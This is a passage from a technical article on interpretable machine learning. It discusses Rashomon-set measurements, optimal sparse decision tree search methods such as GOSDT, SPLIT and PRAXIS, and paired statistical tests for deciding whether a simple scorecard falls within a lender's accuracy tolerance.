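| Banknote (forgeries) | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.03% | similar |
| MNIST 4-9 (handwritten digits) | below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² | none | similar |
| Monks-2 (artificial puzzle) | below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² | none | different |
| Eye State (open or closed, from brain waves) | below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² | none | different |

Of the 38 datasets, 15 had large ratios, seven had ratios of the order of 10⁻³⁹ per cent, and three had small but measurable ones. On the remaining 13, the researchers found no qualifying tree.

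Parikh says the same paper reports ratios above 10 per cent, but the largest ratio in the paper is the 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ per cent for Credit Card and two other datasets. On eight datasets, more than 10 per cent of the sampled trees qualified, but that was before the correction for the labels.

### Large ratios and similar performance

On all 15 datasets with large ratios, the five methods came within about five points of one another in training accuracy. Their test accuracy was also within about five points of their training accuracy, so none overfitted badly. If the 15 were a random sample of datasets with large ratios, finding no exceptions among them would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with the methods performing clearly differently on up to 18 per cent of such datasets. The 15 are not quite a random sample, because the 38 datasets include three versions of the Monks puzzle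 and two datasets each from three other sources.

Part of this result follows from how the researchers measured the ratio. If half of all trees with random questions come within five points of the best method, then CART, which chooses its questions to reduce error, almost certainly will too. Forests and boosted trees also choose their questions this way. The result is more informative about logistic regression and support vector machines, which do not use trees.

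A large ratio may also mean only that nothing predicts the outcome well. When each leaf takes the majority label of its own training rows, a tree cannot make more training errors than a model that gives every case the same answer. So if that constant model's error rate is within five points of the best method's, every tree qualifies, whatever its splits. This would happen with our lender's data, where the constant model errs on 15 per cent of loans and the best baseline on 11.0 per cent. The lender would measure the highest possible ratio but learn nothing about whether a useful scorecard exists.

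Something similar may have happened on Credit Card, Student and Survival, the three datasets where every tree qualified. When the researchers ran the five methods without regularisation, the ratios for these datasets fell from the maximum to below the measurable minimum. They sampled the same kind of trees as before, but an unregularised forest can nearly memorise its training rows, which lowers the error that the trees have to match. An analyst who tunes the baselines carelessly could therefore conclude that hardly any good models exist.

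Voting and HTRU_2 kept large Rashomon ratios without regularisation. On Voting, a model that assigned everyone to one party would do badly, yet three-quarters of the random trees qualified for the Rashomon set. This is probably because most of the recorded votes split along party lines, so almost any few of them reveal a politician's party. All five methods are very accurate on both datasets. The researchers use these datasets to show that large Rashomon sets can also occur in data with little noise.

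### The gap between the measured ratios and the theorem

The random-draw theorem (Theorem 6) guaranteed a good simple model if the simple class was large enough for the Rashomon ratio. At the highest ratio in the experiment, and with the same 99 per cent confidence as before, it requires about

5.3 / (2.9 × 10⁻³⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁹

simple functions. The lender has far fewer. If a scorecard uses eight of 30 yes-or-no features and gives each a whole number of points from −5 to 5, excluding zero, there are about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ possible scorecards. That is too few by 24 orders of magnitude. The theorem therefore gives the lender no assurance that a good scorecard exists, even on the datasets with the largest measured ratios.

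This does not show that good scorecards are rare, because the theorem draws a scorecard's points at random and nobody builds scorecards that way. Labeling a tree's leaves at random would be just as artificial. On Credit Card, all of the sampled trees were good enough once the data had determined their leaf labels.

The estimates are also too low. For each arrangement of questions, the researchers count only the labelling derived from the data, although many others may do equally well. Iris has 100 rows, so a tree with 128 leaves must leave at least 28 leaves empty, and an empty leaf can carry either label without changing the training error. For every good tree that the method counts on Iris, there are therefore at least 2²⁸ (about 268 million) equally good ones. This error varies with the number of rows and how they spread over the leaves, so the ranking of the datasets is also uncertain.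 Semenova and colleagues say that another sampling method might give ratios of a different size, and they use their ratios only to compare datasets.

The mismatch rules out the argument that, because simple models are so numerous, even a tiny share of good models guarantees a simple one. The case for the search now rests on Theorem 7's assumption that good complex models have simple neighbours and on the pattern in the experiment.

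### Reasoning backwards from agreement

In the experiment, a large ratio was a reliable sign that the methods would perform alike. The lender has to reason in the other direction, from five similar scores to the conclusion that many good models exist, and hence that a simple one does.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that this converse "does not always hold", and give Banknote and MNIST 4-9 as exceptions. They judge test accuracy to be similar across methods on the 20 datasets with the highest ratios. Adding Banknote and MNIST 4-9 gives at least 22 datasets on which the methods agreed, of which 15 had large ratios. As a rough estimate, then, inferring a large ratio from agreement would have been right at most about two-thirds of the time. This is weaker support than they suggest when they conclude that a problem on which all methods perform similarly and generalise "is likely to have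 a large Rashomon set".

The measure itself may cause some of the exceptions. The estimated ratio fell when the researchers added columns of random numbers to the six most useful features of a breast cancer dataset, and it rose when they added copies of useful features to the full dataset. Neither change affects how well the best model could predict. MNIST 4-9 has 784 features, one for each pixel, and many of them are little help in identifying the digit, so a tree that picks pixels at random will usually predict poorly even though many good models exist.

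The ratio matters to the lender only as a clue to whether a simple model will do. Two of the five methods, logistic regression and CART, are fairly simple. Agreement among all five means that these two perform about as well as the complex methods, as they did on Banknote and MNIST 4-9. So when the methods agree, the analyst has already found a fairly simple model that performs well and does not need to infer anything about Rashomon sets.

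The inference would be useful for finding models even simpler than logistic regression or CART, such as an eight-item scorecard. A logistic regression on MNIST 4-9 can have 784 weights, and a tuned CART tree may have dozens of leaves. The researchers did not search for scorecards, rule lists or optimal sparse trees on the 38 datasets, so they did not test whether agreement predicts that a constrained search will succeed. A direct test would measure how closely the complex methods agree, leaving out the simple ones, and then check how often a sparse model comes within the tolerance. Agreement would mislead the analyst in the earlier example of loans that default when exactly one of two conditions holds.

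Methods can also disagree when a simple, accurate rule exists. In Monks-2, the answer is yes when exactly two of six attributes take their first listed value. That rule is easy to follow, but a weighted sum of the attributes cannot express it, and a tree needs many branches. The five methods differed widely, and no sampled tree came close to the best of them. Semenova and colleagues suggest that an analyst whose methods disagree might move to a more complex class of models. Here that would produce an accurate model, but the analyst might never notice that a one-sentence rule works as well.

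The tolerance also matters, because it determines what counts as agreement. Five points is ten times the half-point that our lender was willing to lose. If the best method errs on 11 per cent of loans, a five-point tolerance allows a model that errs on 16 per cent. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the right tolerance as dependent on the application. It defines the Rashomon set by errors on test data, relative to any reference model that performs satisfactorily, which is closer to the lender's position than a definition based on training error. An analyst who uses agreement as a signal should judge it at the tolerance that the decision requires, and the experiment provides no evidence about tolerances as narrow as the lender's.

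### Other ways to count good models

The 2019 version of the paper instead used the ratio to choose how complex a model should be. Semenova and colleagues fitted trees of increasing depth to the 38 classification datasets and polynomials of increasing degree to 14 regression datasets. For each dataset, they plotted the lowest training error against the Rashomon ratio. As the models became more complex, the error at first fell while the ratio stayed about the same or grew. Then the error barely improved and the ratio shrank. A curve shaped like the Greek letter Γ appeared in all 52 datasets. The researchers found that its corner was often a good choice of complexity, since a class more complex than that adds many bad models and hardly any accuracy. The 2022 version leaves the curve out. To use it, an analyst would have to estimate a ratio at every level of complexity, whereas ordinary cross-validation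 can choose the depth of a tree with less work.

The 2019 version also addresses the problem of counting the same model many times. Its pattern Rashomon ratio counts two models as one if they make the same predictions on every row of the data, as do a score based on age in years and the same score based on age in days. But for a very flexible class, the ratio depends only on the tolerance and the number of rows. With 20 rows, there are 1,048,576 possible sets of yes-or-no predictions, of which 21 have at most one error. A five-point tolerance allows one error in 20 rows, so the pattern ratio approaches 0.002 per cent.

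*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) starts from this unrestricted case. It defines the "largest possible Rashomon set" as all sets of predictions that are nearly as accurate as an estimated optimum, whether or not any known kind of model could produce them. This gives an upper limit on how much good models can vary. The lender cannot use it to determine whether a scorecard is among the good models, since ordinary learning may be unable to produce some of these sets of predictions.

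A more practical approach is to count only models that standard algorithms produce. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) does this across several kinds of model. The name combines "Rashomon" with CASH, the usual abbreviation for choosing an algorithm and its settings together. A CASHomon set contains every model that any of the chosen algorithms can produce, at any permitted setting, whose error is within the tolerance of the best model's error.

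They drew 8,000 settings for each of five or six algorithms, giving at least 40,000 candidates per dataset. Fitting them all takes a lot of computation, so their search method fits some and uses the results to predict the error of the rest and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then fits the candidate most useful for determining which model is best and which others are close enough in error to belong in the set with it. On average over nine datasets, it identified members of the set more accurately than random sampling or a search for the single best model.

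They set the tolerance at 5 per cent of the best model's error, which is much stricter than five percentage points. If a lender's best model erred on 11 per cent of loans, the tolerance would be 0.55 percentage points. They measured classification error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The table shows how many members of each kind the search found. An elastic net is a linear or logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights and can set some to zero. The single trees include CART trees and optimised sparse trees, though the optimised trees were available only for datasets with yes-or-no features.

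| Dataset | Elastic nets | Single trees | Support vector machines | Neural networks | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending), yes-or-no features | 22 | 52 | 20 | 66 | 178 |
| COMPAS, original features | 40 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 297 |
| FICO (credit) | 33 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 288 |
| German Credit | 61 | 0 | 135 | 7 | 154 |
| Breast Cancer | 234 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| Synthetic | 0 | 0 | 17 | 328 | 0 |
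| Car Evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Monk 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bike Sharing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 346 |

Elastic nets or single trees were among the near-best models on five of the nine datasets. All the kinds of model were near-best on only one dataset, the version of COMPAS with yes-or-no features. An elastic net was the best model on both Breast Cancer and German Credit, although single trees, support vector machines and boosted trees all fell outside the tolerance on Breast Cancer. An analyst who looked for a simple model only when all the methods agreed would not have looked for one on either dataset, even though a linear model predicted best on both.

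The four datasets where no elastic net or tree qualified do not all require a black box. Ewald and colleagues generated the synthetic data from a short formula: the sum of two features plus their product, with a little noise. An elastic net misses the product unless the analyst supplies it as a feature, but a GAM that allows one two-feature term could represent the formula exactly. On Monk 2, a neural network made perfect predictions. The margin for qualifying was five per cent of the best model's error, which was zero here, so only perfect models could qualify.

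The counts depend partly on the range of settings Ewald and colleagues chose, and several settings can produce the same model, so finding 178 boosted trees and 22 elastic nets does not mean that good boosted trees are eight times as common. They have not yet studied how the mixture changes with the tolerance. Their method also does not select for models that people can read. An analyst who wants one has to restrict the search to interpretable classes from the start and accept the drawbacks of a constrained search.

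## The cost of constrained search and how a baseline reduces it

Restricting a search to readable models usually makes it slower, even though there are fewer candidates. Boosting can make up for a poor early tree by adding another, but a single tree with eight leaves has room for only a few questions, so a poor question takes the place of a better one. An algorithm therefore has to choose the questions together, and the number of combinations is enormous.

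### A short rule that is hard to find

Requiring a model to take a particular form can by itself make learning hard. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that predicts default if any of three clauses holds. Suppose the table has 30 yes-or-no features and some rule of this kind fits every row. Each clause can require a feature to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3^90, or about 10^43, ways to write such a rule.

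Cited results from 1988 and 1994 show that no algorithm can reliably find a suitable rule in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n) unless RP = NP. Few computer scientists expect that equation to hold, since it would mean that fast algorithms that make random choices could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The longer form of the rule, a list of three-way "or" statements, is easy to learn. Thirty features give 60 possible conditions, so there are 60³ = 216,000 possible statements. An algorithm can start with all of them and delete each one that is false for a borrower who defaulted. It then predicts default whenever all the remaining statements hold. The statements in the true rule hold for every defaulter, so the algorithm never deletes them, and every other borrower violates at least one of them. One pass through the table therefore produces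 a formula with no training errors.

The long formula may contain thousands of statements, and the number of rows needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with n³, compared with n for the short formula. The method also depends on clean labels, since wrongly recording a single borrower as a defaulter could make the algorithm delete parts of the true rule. If the labels are clean, the long formula would show a lender that perfect training accuracy is attainable, but not that a short rule can attain it, because the algorithm may return a formula that no three clauses can express.

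### Why greedy trees fall short

Finding the best sparse decision tree is also hard in the worst case. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) quotes a figure of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four for only 20 yes-or-no features. CART avoids the problem by greedily picking, at each step, the question that best separates the classes immediately. Pruning may later remove questions, but CART never replaces one.

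This goes wrong in the earlier example, where loans default when exactly one of two conditions holds. Half of the borrowers who meet the first condition default, and so do half of those who don't, so splitting on that condition alone appears useless. The same is true of the second condition. The perfect four-leaf tree has to begin with one of these two conditions, but CART will probably begin with whichever of the twenty irrelevant columns happens to correlate with default in the sample.

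Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that, for any permitted depth, there are data on which a greedy tree does hardly better than a coin toss while a partly optimised tree of the same depth is almost perfect. The gap is smaller on real data. They cite two studies in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by an average of one or two percentage points, and by as much as ten on some datasets. Even the average gap would exceed our lender's tolerance of half a point.

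### Branch and bound

To do better, an algorithm needs a score for the whole tree. The usual one is the sum introduced earlier, with size measured in leaves:

score = misclassified training rows / N + λ × number of leaves

where N is the number of training rows. With 1,000 rows and λ = 0.005, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than five errors.

Branch-and-bound algorithms find the tree with the lowest score without trying every tree. They work on yes-or-no questions, so a numerical feature such as income first becomes a series of questions about whether it is below a given cut-off.

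1. Take the whole table as a problem to solve. A single leaf is one possible answer, so its score is an upper bound on the best score. If 150 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, that is 0.150 + 0.005 = 0.155.
2. Set a lower bound, a score that no tree can beat. Any tree that asks a question has at least two leaves, so even without errors it scores 0.010.
3. Divide the rows by a question. Each part is a smaller problem with its own bounds, and the best score after that question is the sum of the best scores for the two parts.
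4. Discard a question if its two lower bounds add up to more than the two upper bounds of some other question.
5. Repeat this within the parts, using each improvement to tighten the bounds of the larger problems above them.
6. Stop when the upper and lower bounds for the whole table meet. No tree within the permitted depth can then have a lower score.

Different sequences of questions can lead to the same set of rows, so these algorithms store the answers they have found and reuse them.

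The algorithm uses most of its time to rule trees out. If the best possible tree scores 0.140, the algorithm may find it early, but every other question still starts with a lower bound of about 0.020, which assumes that two leaves could be enough to avoid all errors. The algorithm must examine a great many subtrees to raise each of these bounds above 0.140.

### Three guesses from a boosted model

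A baseline can shorten the search because it indicates how many errors a good model is likely to make, and on which rows. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) first fit gradient-boosted trees, then use them to make three guesses.

They first reduce the number of cut-offs the search must consider. A table with 20,000 different incomes has 19,999 possible cut-offs for income alone. In one of their datasets, on reoffending in the Netherlands, nine features produce 53,890. They list the cut-offs that the boosted trees use, remove the least important one, refit the trees, and repeat this until training accuracy falls. The search then considers only the remaining cut-offs.

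Theorem 4.1 limits what this can cost. Let T be the original boosted model, and let t′ be any single tree that makes the same predictions on the training rows as the boosted model with fewer cut-offs. Let t* be the tree with the best score on those cut-offs. If H stands for the number of leaves, then

training error of t* − training error of T ≤ λ(H(t′) − H(t*))

The theorem holds because the search could have chosen t′, whose training error is no higher than T's, so the tree it does choose, t*, must score at least as well. At λ = 0.001, if t′ has 25 leaves and t* has ten, then t*'s training error is at most 1.5 percentage points higher than the boosted model's. McTavish and colleagues expect t′ to be fairly small in many cases, because its predictions are only yes or no and tend to change smoothly with the features. But to guarantee the lender's half a point, t′ could have at most five more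 leaves than t*. The theorem also does not cover errors on new loans.

The boosted model can also suggest a maximum depth. Theorem 4.2 gives a depth at which single trees have at least the capacity of an ensemble, as measured by VC dimension. For K small trees, each from a class with VC dimension V, that depth is

log₂[(KV + K)(3 ln(KV + K) + 2)], rounded up

For ten trees of depth three, taking V = 8, the product is about 90 × 15.5 = 1,395. Its logarithm is 10.4, so the depth is 11. For 100 such trees it is 15. A tree of depth 11 can have 2,048 leaves, too many for anyone to read. Equal capacity also does not ensure equal accuracy on a particular table. McTavish and colleagues call the bound conservative and use depth limits of two to five in most of their experiments. They also found that a high limit can make the search slower than no limit at all, because the search can reuse fewer stored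 answers.

The last guess replaces the weak lower bounds. For any subset of the rows,

guessed lower bound = baseline errors in the subset / N + λ

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 rows, λ is 0.005, and the baseline makes 40 errors in some subset. The guessed bound is 0.040 + 0.005 = 0.045. A single leaf would make 80 errors there and score 0.085, so the algorithm looks for a better subtree. It finds one with three leaves and 30 errors, which scores 0.030 + 0.015 = 0.045. This equals the guessed bound, so the algorithm treats the subset as solved. With the ordinary bound of 0.010, it would have kept searching.

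The guesses also help at the top of the tree. If the baseline makes 110 errors in the whole table, the total stays 110 however a question divides the rows, so every question starts with a bound of 0.120 instead of 0.020. When the best tree so far scores 0.140, the algorithm has to close a gap of 0.020 rather than 0.120.

These bounds are not proven, unlike those in ordinary branch and bound. In the example, a four-leaf subtree with 20 errors would have scored 0.040, but the algorithm would have stopped before finding it. Theorem 4.3 guarantees that the final score exceeds the best possible one by at most the share of rows that the baseline gets wrong and the optimal tree gets right. If the baseline errs on 110 of 1,000 rows and the optimal tree on 120, with 100 of those errors in common, the excess is at most ten rows in 1,000, or 0.010. The overlap is likely to be large on noisy data, because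 any model will mispredict borrowers who default through bad luck.

### Run times and accuracy

McTavish and colleagues tested the guesses on six real datasets and an artificial one. They used two branch-and-bound programs: GOSDT, which minimises the score above, and DL8.5, which limits the depth but does not penalise leaves. Each run had one processor core, about 125 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes. GOSDT ran out of time or memory on all six real datasets when it had a depth limit of five but none of the other guesses. The table gives GOSDT's average times with guesses, using the baseline the researchers chose for each dataset in their main experiments.

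| Dataset | Possible yes-or-no questions | Time with guessed cut-offs | Time with guessed cut-offs and bounds | Test accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 134 | 35 s | 26 s | 68.1% |
| Broward (reoffending) | 588 | 1.7 s | 0.3 s | 60.3% |
| Netherlands (reoffending) | 53,890 | 214 s | 124 s | 71.3% |
| FICO (credit) | 1,917 | 48 s | 10 s | 71.2% |
| Takeaway (use of a coupon) | 87 | 119 s | 46 s | 74.5% |
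| Restaurant (use of a coupon) | 87 | 175 s | 97 s | 75.7% |

Most of the speed-up came from reducing the cut-offs, which allowed searches that had failed to finish in minutes or seconds. The guessed bounds then cut GOSDT's times by a further 25 to 80 per cent. Test accuracy was close to that of 100 boosted trees of depth three, and sometimes higher. On one part of the COMPAS data, with a depth limit of three, GOSDT took half a second to find a tree with seven leaves and a test accuracy of 68.9 per cent. Raising the limit to five gave a tree with nine leaves and a test accuracy of 69.6 per cent, but the search took 35 seconds.

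The guessed bounds mattered far more for DL8.5. On the Netherlands data they reduced the average time from 293 seconds to 0.14, but test accuracy fell from 71.6 to 70.9 per cent, slightly more than our lender would accept. McTavish and colleagues write that training accuracy sometimes falls by one per cent when they add the guessed bounds. In their tables it falls by as much as 3.9 points, for DL8.5 on Broward. In that case test accuracy rose by 1.4 points, so the more thorough search had probably been fitting noise.

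A larger baseline was not always more useful. On FICO, a baseline of 40 boosted trees with one question each left few enough cut-offs for GOSDT to finish. With each of the three larger baselines, GOSDT ran out of time or memory, and the trees it had found by then were at most slightly more accurate. McTavish and colleagues suggest that when several baselines perform about equally well, using the one with the fewest cut-offs can save time.

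### When the baseline misleads

Theorem 4.1 guarantees a tree nearly as good as the baseline, so the guarantee is weak if the baseline is poor. In the artificial dataset of 100 points on two interlocking spirals, a baseline of 40 one-question trees classifies only 75 per cent of the points correctly. With guesses from this baseline, GOSDT and DL8.5 finished much sooner than without guesses, but could return trees with a worse balance of accuracy and size. These trees were still at least as accurate as the baseline. With 20 boosted trees of depth three as the baseline, the results were about as good as without guesses.

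A sum of one-question trees cannot represent interactions between features, so it is a bad guide to any outcome that depends on a combination of them. In the earlier example, loans default when exactly one of two conditions holds. If the baseline is the best additive score, it is right for three of the four combinations and wrong for the 250 borrowers in 1,000 who meet both conditions. GOSDT first splits on the first condition. The baseline makes no errors among borrowers who do not meet it, so the algorithm splits them on the second condition and separates them perfectly. Among those who do meet it, the guessed bound is 0.250 + 0.005 = 0.255. A single leaf makes 250 errors and has the same score, so the algorithm accepts the leaf. The finished tree has three leaves and misclassifies a quarter of the loans, although a fourth leaf would have made it perfect.

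McTavish and colleagues tell users to check the baseline's performance first. An error rate of 25 per cent is suspicious if another standard method does much better, but otherwise it may only mean that the outcome is hard to predict, as many are. Users therefore have a reason to fit several kinds of baseline before choosing one to guide the search.

An overfitted baseline makes almost no errors on the training rows, so the guessed bounds are barely higher than the ordinary ones and save little time, though they also do little harm.

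### The time cost of sparsity

The most extensive measurements of training time come from Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 79 of them for classification. Each method had one processor core and at most 300 seconds for the final fit. GOSDT, in the version that McTavish and colleagues released, took about a hundred times as long to train as ordinary greedy trees. Its trees were much smaller but predicted slightly worse.

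Billa and colleagues call the extra time an "interpretability tax", but its size depends on the kind of interpretable model. The slowest classifier was a GAM built from neural networks, which would have run faster on a graphics processor. Logistic regression and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are GAMs fitted by boosting, were both faster than GOSDT.

A few minutes hardly matter to a lender that refits its model once a year, but tuning multiplies that time. Trying 50 settings at five minutes each takes more than four hours, even without cross-validation. Billa and colleagues therefore capped tuning at 6,000 seconds, so the slower methods may have had fewer chances to find good settings.

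### Faster tree searches

Babbar and colleagues examined large collections of near-optimal trees and found that a greedy algorithm would usually have picked the same questions near the leaves, but often not near the top. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore saves time by considering every combination of questions only down to a chosen level and completing each candidate tree greedily below it. After choosing the upper part, it replaces the greedy subtrees with optimal ones.

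SPLIT's branch-and-bound search sets both the upper and lower bounds at the chosen level to the score of a greedy subtree, so it treats everything below that level as solved. The ordinary greedy learner's role is similar to that of the boosted model in the earlier method. However, SPLIT is guaranteed to score at least as well on the training data as a fully greedy tree under the same limits, while the boosted model's guesses have no such guarantee.

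The reduction in work grows quickly with the number of questions. For trees of depth five, SPLIT is fastest when it searches the top two levels fully, and its work then grows with the cube of the number of questions. With 100 questions, that is about a million units of work for each row, while a full search may involve (2 × 100)⁵, or 3.2 × 10¹¹, subproblems. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, SPLIT took about ten seconds and GOSDT took about a thousand, with similar scores on test data.

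An even faster version, LicketySPLIT, tries each possible first question with a greedy tree beneath it, keeps the best question, and repeats the process on each part of the data that question creates. It usually took about a second on the same data. It would also solve the loan example with two conditions, because once it has tried the first condition, the greedy step finds the second immediately.

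### Listing all the good trees

Other algorithms find the Rashomon set of sparse trees, which is every such tree within the tolerance of the best one. A lender can then look through the set for trees that avoid a doubtful feature or treat groups of applicants more equally, without building those preferences into the search. Finding the whole set exactly takes much more time and memory than searching for one tree.

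PRAXIS, the algorithm of Heile and colleagues, comes close to the exact list with far less computation. It starts with a limit, the highest score a tree may have to be on the list. For each question that could split the data, it uses a modified LicketySPLIT to quickly build a good tree for each part. If their combined score exceeds the limit, PRAXIS drops the question. Otherwise it searches each part for trees, using the overall limit minus the score of the quick tree in the other part. If it later finds a lower-scoring tree in that other part, it raises the limit for the first. Every tree on the list is guaranteed to be within the overall limit, but PRAXIS may miss some that qualify.

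On 22 datasets for which Heile and colleagues had the exact list, the method recovered at least 98 per cent of the trees on average. The table compares its times with those of SORTeD, an exact method, and RESPLIT, an approximate method by Babbar and colleagues. The trees have a maximum depth of five and scores within three per cent of the best.

| Dataset | Rows | Yes-or-no questions | PRAXIS | RESPLIT | SORTeD |
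|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s | 12 s | 7 s |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 s | 39 min | 18 h |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s | 43 min | 34 h |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min | not finished | not finished |

These runs used λ = 0.02, so each leaf had to reduce training error by two percentage points, and the trees were very small. With smaller penalties, the lists can grow long, and longer lists take more time.

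PRAXIS can also be used to find a single tree. Heile and colleagues could compare it with an exact solver on up to 50 datasets for each penalty, and its best tree had the optimal score on all of them. On a dataset of online news articles, it took less than three minutes, while the exact solver took more than 20 hours. These scores are optimal only for the cut-offs that Heile and colleagues kept. Like Babbar and colleagues, they mostly chose the cut-offs with the boosted-model method of McTavish and colleagues, so the faster algorithms still mostly relied on a baseline model.

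A baseline could also set the budget, since PRAXIS accepts any value. Suppose the lender's best baseline errs on 11.0 per cent of loans and the tolerance is half a percentage point. With λ = 0.001, a tree with eight leaves and an 11.5 per cent error rate scores 0.115 + 0.008 = 0.123. If PRAXIS returns an empty list at that budget, there is probably no tree of that size within the tolerance. If it returns any trees, the lender still has to test them on held-out loans, because the scores come from training data. Setting the budget this way would answer the lender's question more directly than measuring distance from the best tree, which may itself be too inaccurate to use.

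### GAMs and scorecards

GAMs are easier to enumerate than trees because their weights can change gradually. Heile and colleagues note that the set of good GAMs can be approximated by sampling weights near the best ones. Scorecards use whole-number points, so, like trees, they require a search through separate combinations.

For scorecards that convert points into risk, a standard baseline gives a true lower bound on training loss. Such a scorecard is a logistic regression whose weights must be whole numbers multiplied by a common scale factor. A logistic regression fitted to the same features, with no penalty or restriction on its weights, must therefore have a training loss at least as low as that of any scorecard. A branch-and-bound algorithm can fix the points for one feature, refit the other weights without the whole-number restriction, and discard the branch if the resulting loss is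 already higher than that of a known scorecard. If the unrestricted regression's loss is too high, the lender can rule out scorecards using those features without searching at all. Rounding the regression's weights produces a scorecard quickly, but doesn't guarantee a good one.

### Language models as search tools

Some work from 2026 uses language models to propose interpretable models or their features. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) studies decision trees that a language model helps to generate for tables with few labelled rows. Four such methods took between ten seconds and 67 minutes on three datasets. The slowest, StepZSDT, used about 454,000 tokens on a table of emails. The datasets are public and well known, so a language model may have been trained on descriptions of them, which would make its trees look better than they would on a lender's private records.

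Language models may be more useful where the raw data have no meaningful columns. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) presents DEFT, which grows a tree on DNA sequences and uses a language model to suggest new features at each node. This takes more computation per node than growing an ordinary tree. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a language model repeatedly revises and evaluates features written in plain language, guided partly by the classifier's errors.

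These searches do not prove that no better model exists, so comparison with a baseline is the main way to detect a poor result. The baseline needs to be chosen with more care than usual, because a tree that uses newly invented features may beat boosted trees fitted to the original columns just by having better information. To measure how much performance the tree loses by being simple, the analyst has to give the boosted trees the new features as well.

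## Deciding whether an accuracy gap is real and matters

Suppose the lender's search has produced a scorecard that misclassifies 11.8 per cent of 2,000 held-out loans, while its best baseline, a set of boosted trees, misclassifies 11.0 per cent. The accuracy gap of 0.8 percentage points exceeds the lender's tolerance of half a point. But another 2,000 loans would have given a different gap, so the lender should estimate how much the gap varies between samples before rejecting the scorecard or searching further.

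### Comparing two models on the same cases

Both models scored the same loans, so the lender can sort the loans by which model got them right.

| | Scorecard right | Scorecard wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 1,712 | 68 |
| Baseline wrong | 52 | 168 |

The gap of (68 − 52) / 2,000 = 0.8 percentage points comes entirely from the 120 loans that only one model got right. If the models were equally accurate, each would have an equal chance of being the one that got a given loan right. Under that assumption, McNemar's test gives a probability of about 17 per cent for a split at least as uneven as 68 to 52. This is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the gap is not statistically significant.

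The standard error of the gap is

√[68 + 52 − (68 − 52)² / 2,000] / 2,000 ≈ 0.55 points

so the 95 per cent interval is 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.55, or about −0.3 to 1.9 points. If the lender had tested the models on two separate samples of 2,000 loans, the interval would have run from about −1.2 to 2.8. Pairing narrows it because the 168 loans that defeat both models cancel out of the difference.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a tiny standard error, although the run is only one independent experiment. If some of the lender's borrowers took out several loans, the borrower is the independent unit. The lender can then resample borrowers with replacement many times, keeping each borrower's loans together, and calculate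 the gap for each sample. The spread of these gaps gives the interval.

### Splits, tuning and the best of several baselines

The interval also treats the two models as fixed. That suits a lender deciding whether to use these particular models, but a claim that scorecards generally do well on such data must also account for how results vary with the training rows. Parikh cites a study in which the way researchers split the data often affected results more than random seeds or algorithm settings did. An analyst can repeat the comparison on several splits and calculate the difference between the models on each, but the repetitions are not independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, so an ordinary t-test on the ten differences will usually make the result look too certain.

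With several splits, the analyst has to repeat the tuning inside each one, which is called nested cross-validation. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, held out each fifth of a dataset in turn, chose settings by three-fold cross-validation on the other four fifths, refitted the model on all four and scored it on the held-out fifth. At five minutes a fit, trying 50 settings this way would take the lender about 63 hours instead of four.

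The analyst should put similar effort into tuning the standard and interpretable models, measured by both the number of settings tried and the computing time. In Krishnamoorthy's experiments, tuning took about 8 seconds per outer fold for XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, and 126 seconds for RuleFit, which extracts rules from an ensemble of trees and combines them in a sparse linear model. RuleFit would get through far fewer settings if both had the same time, and would use far more computation if both tried the same number of settings. Reporting both measures lets a reader judge whether one model had an advantage.

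Picking the best of several baselines by test score tends to make the accuracy gap look larger than it is. Suppose five baselines are equally accurate, and for each pair there are 120 test loans in 2,000 that only one of the two gets right. The highest-scoring of the five will look about 0.45 points more accurate than it really is, on average, and the highest-scoring of twenty about 0.7 points. Even the 0.45-point error is nearly as large as the lender's tolerance. Trying dozens of scorecards against one baseline and keeping the best has the opposite effect, making the gap look smaller.

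The lender can avoid this by choosing the best baseline before looking at the test data. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) tried roughly a hundred settings per method and selected the best models on validation data. They expected those scores to be too optimistic, so they measured the selected models again on unused test data. Alternatively, the lender can require the scorecard to come within the tolerance of every baseline, which removes the need to choose one.

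### Showing that a gap is within the tolerance

A non-significant gap does not mean that the models are equally good. The lender's interval includes zero, but it also includes a loss of 1.9 points, nearly four times the tolerance. Almost any gap would fail to reach significance with few enough test cases, and even a trivial gap would reach it with enough of them, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) observes of an experiment with more than eleven thousand paired trials.

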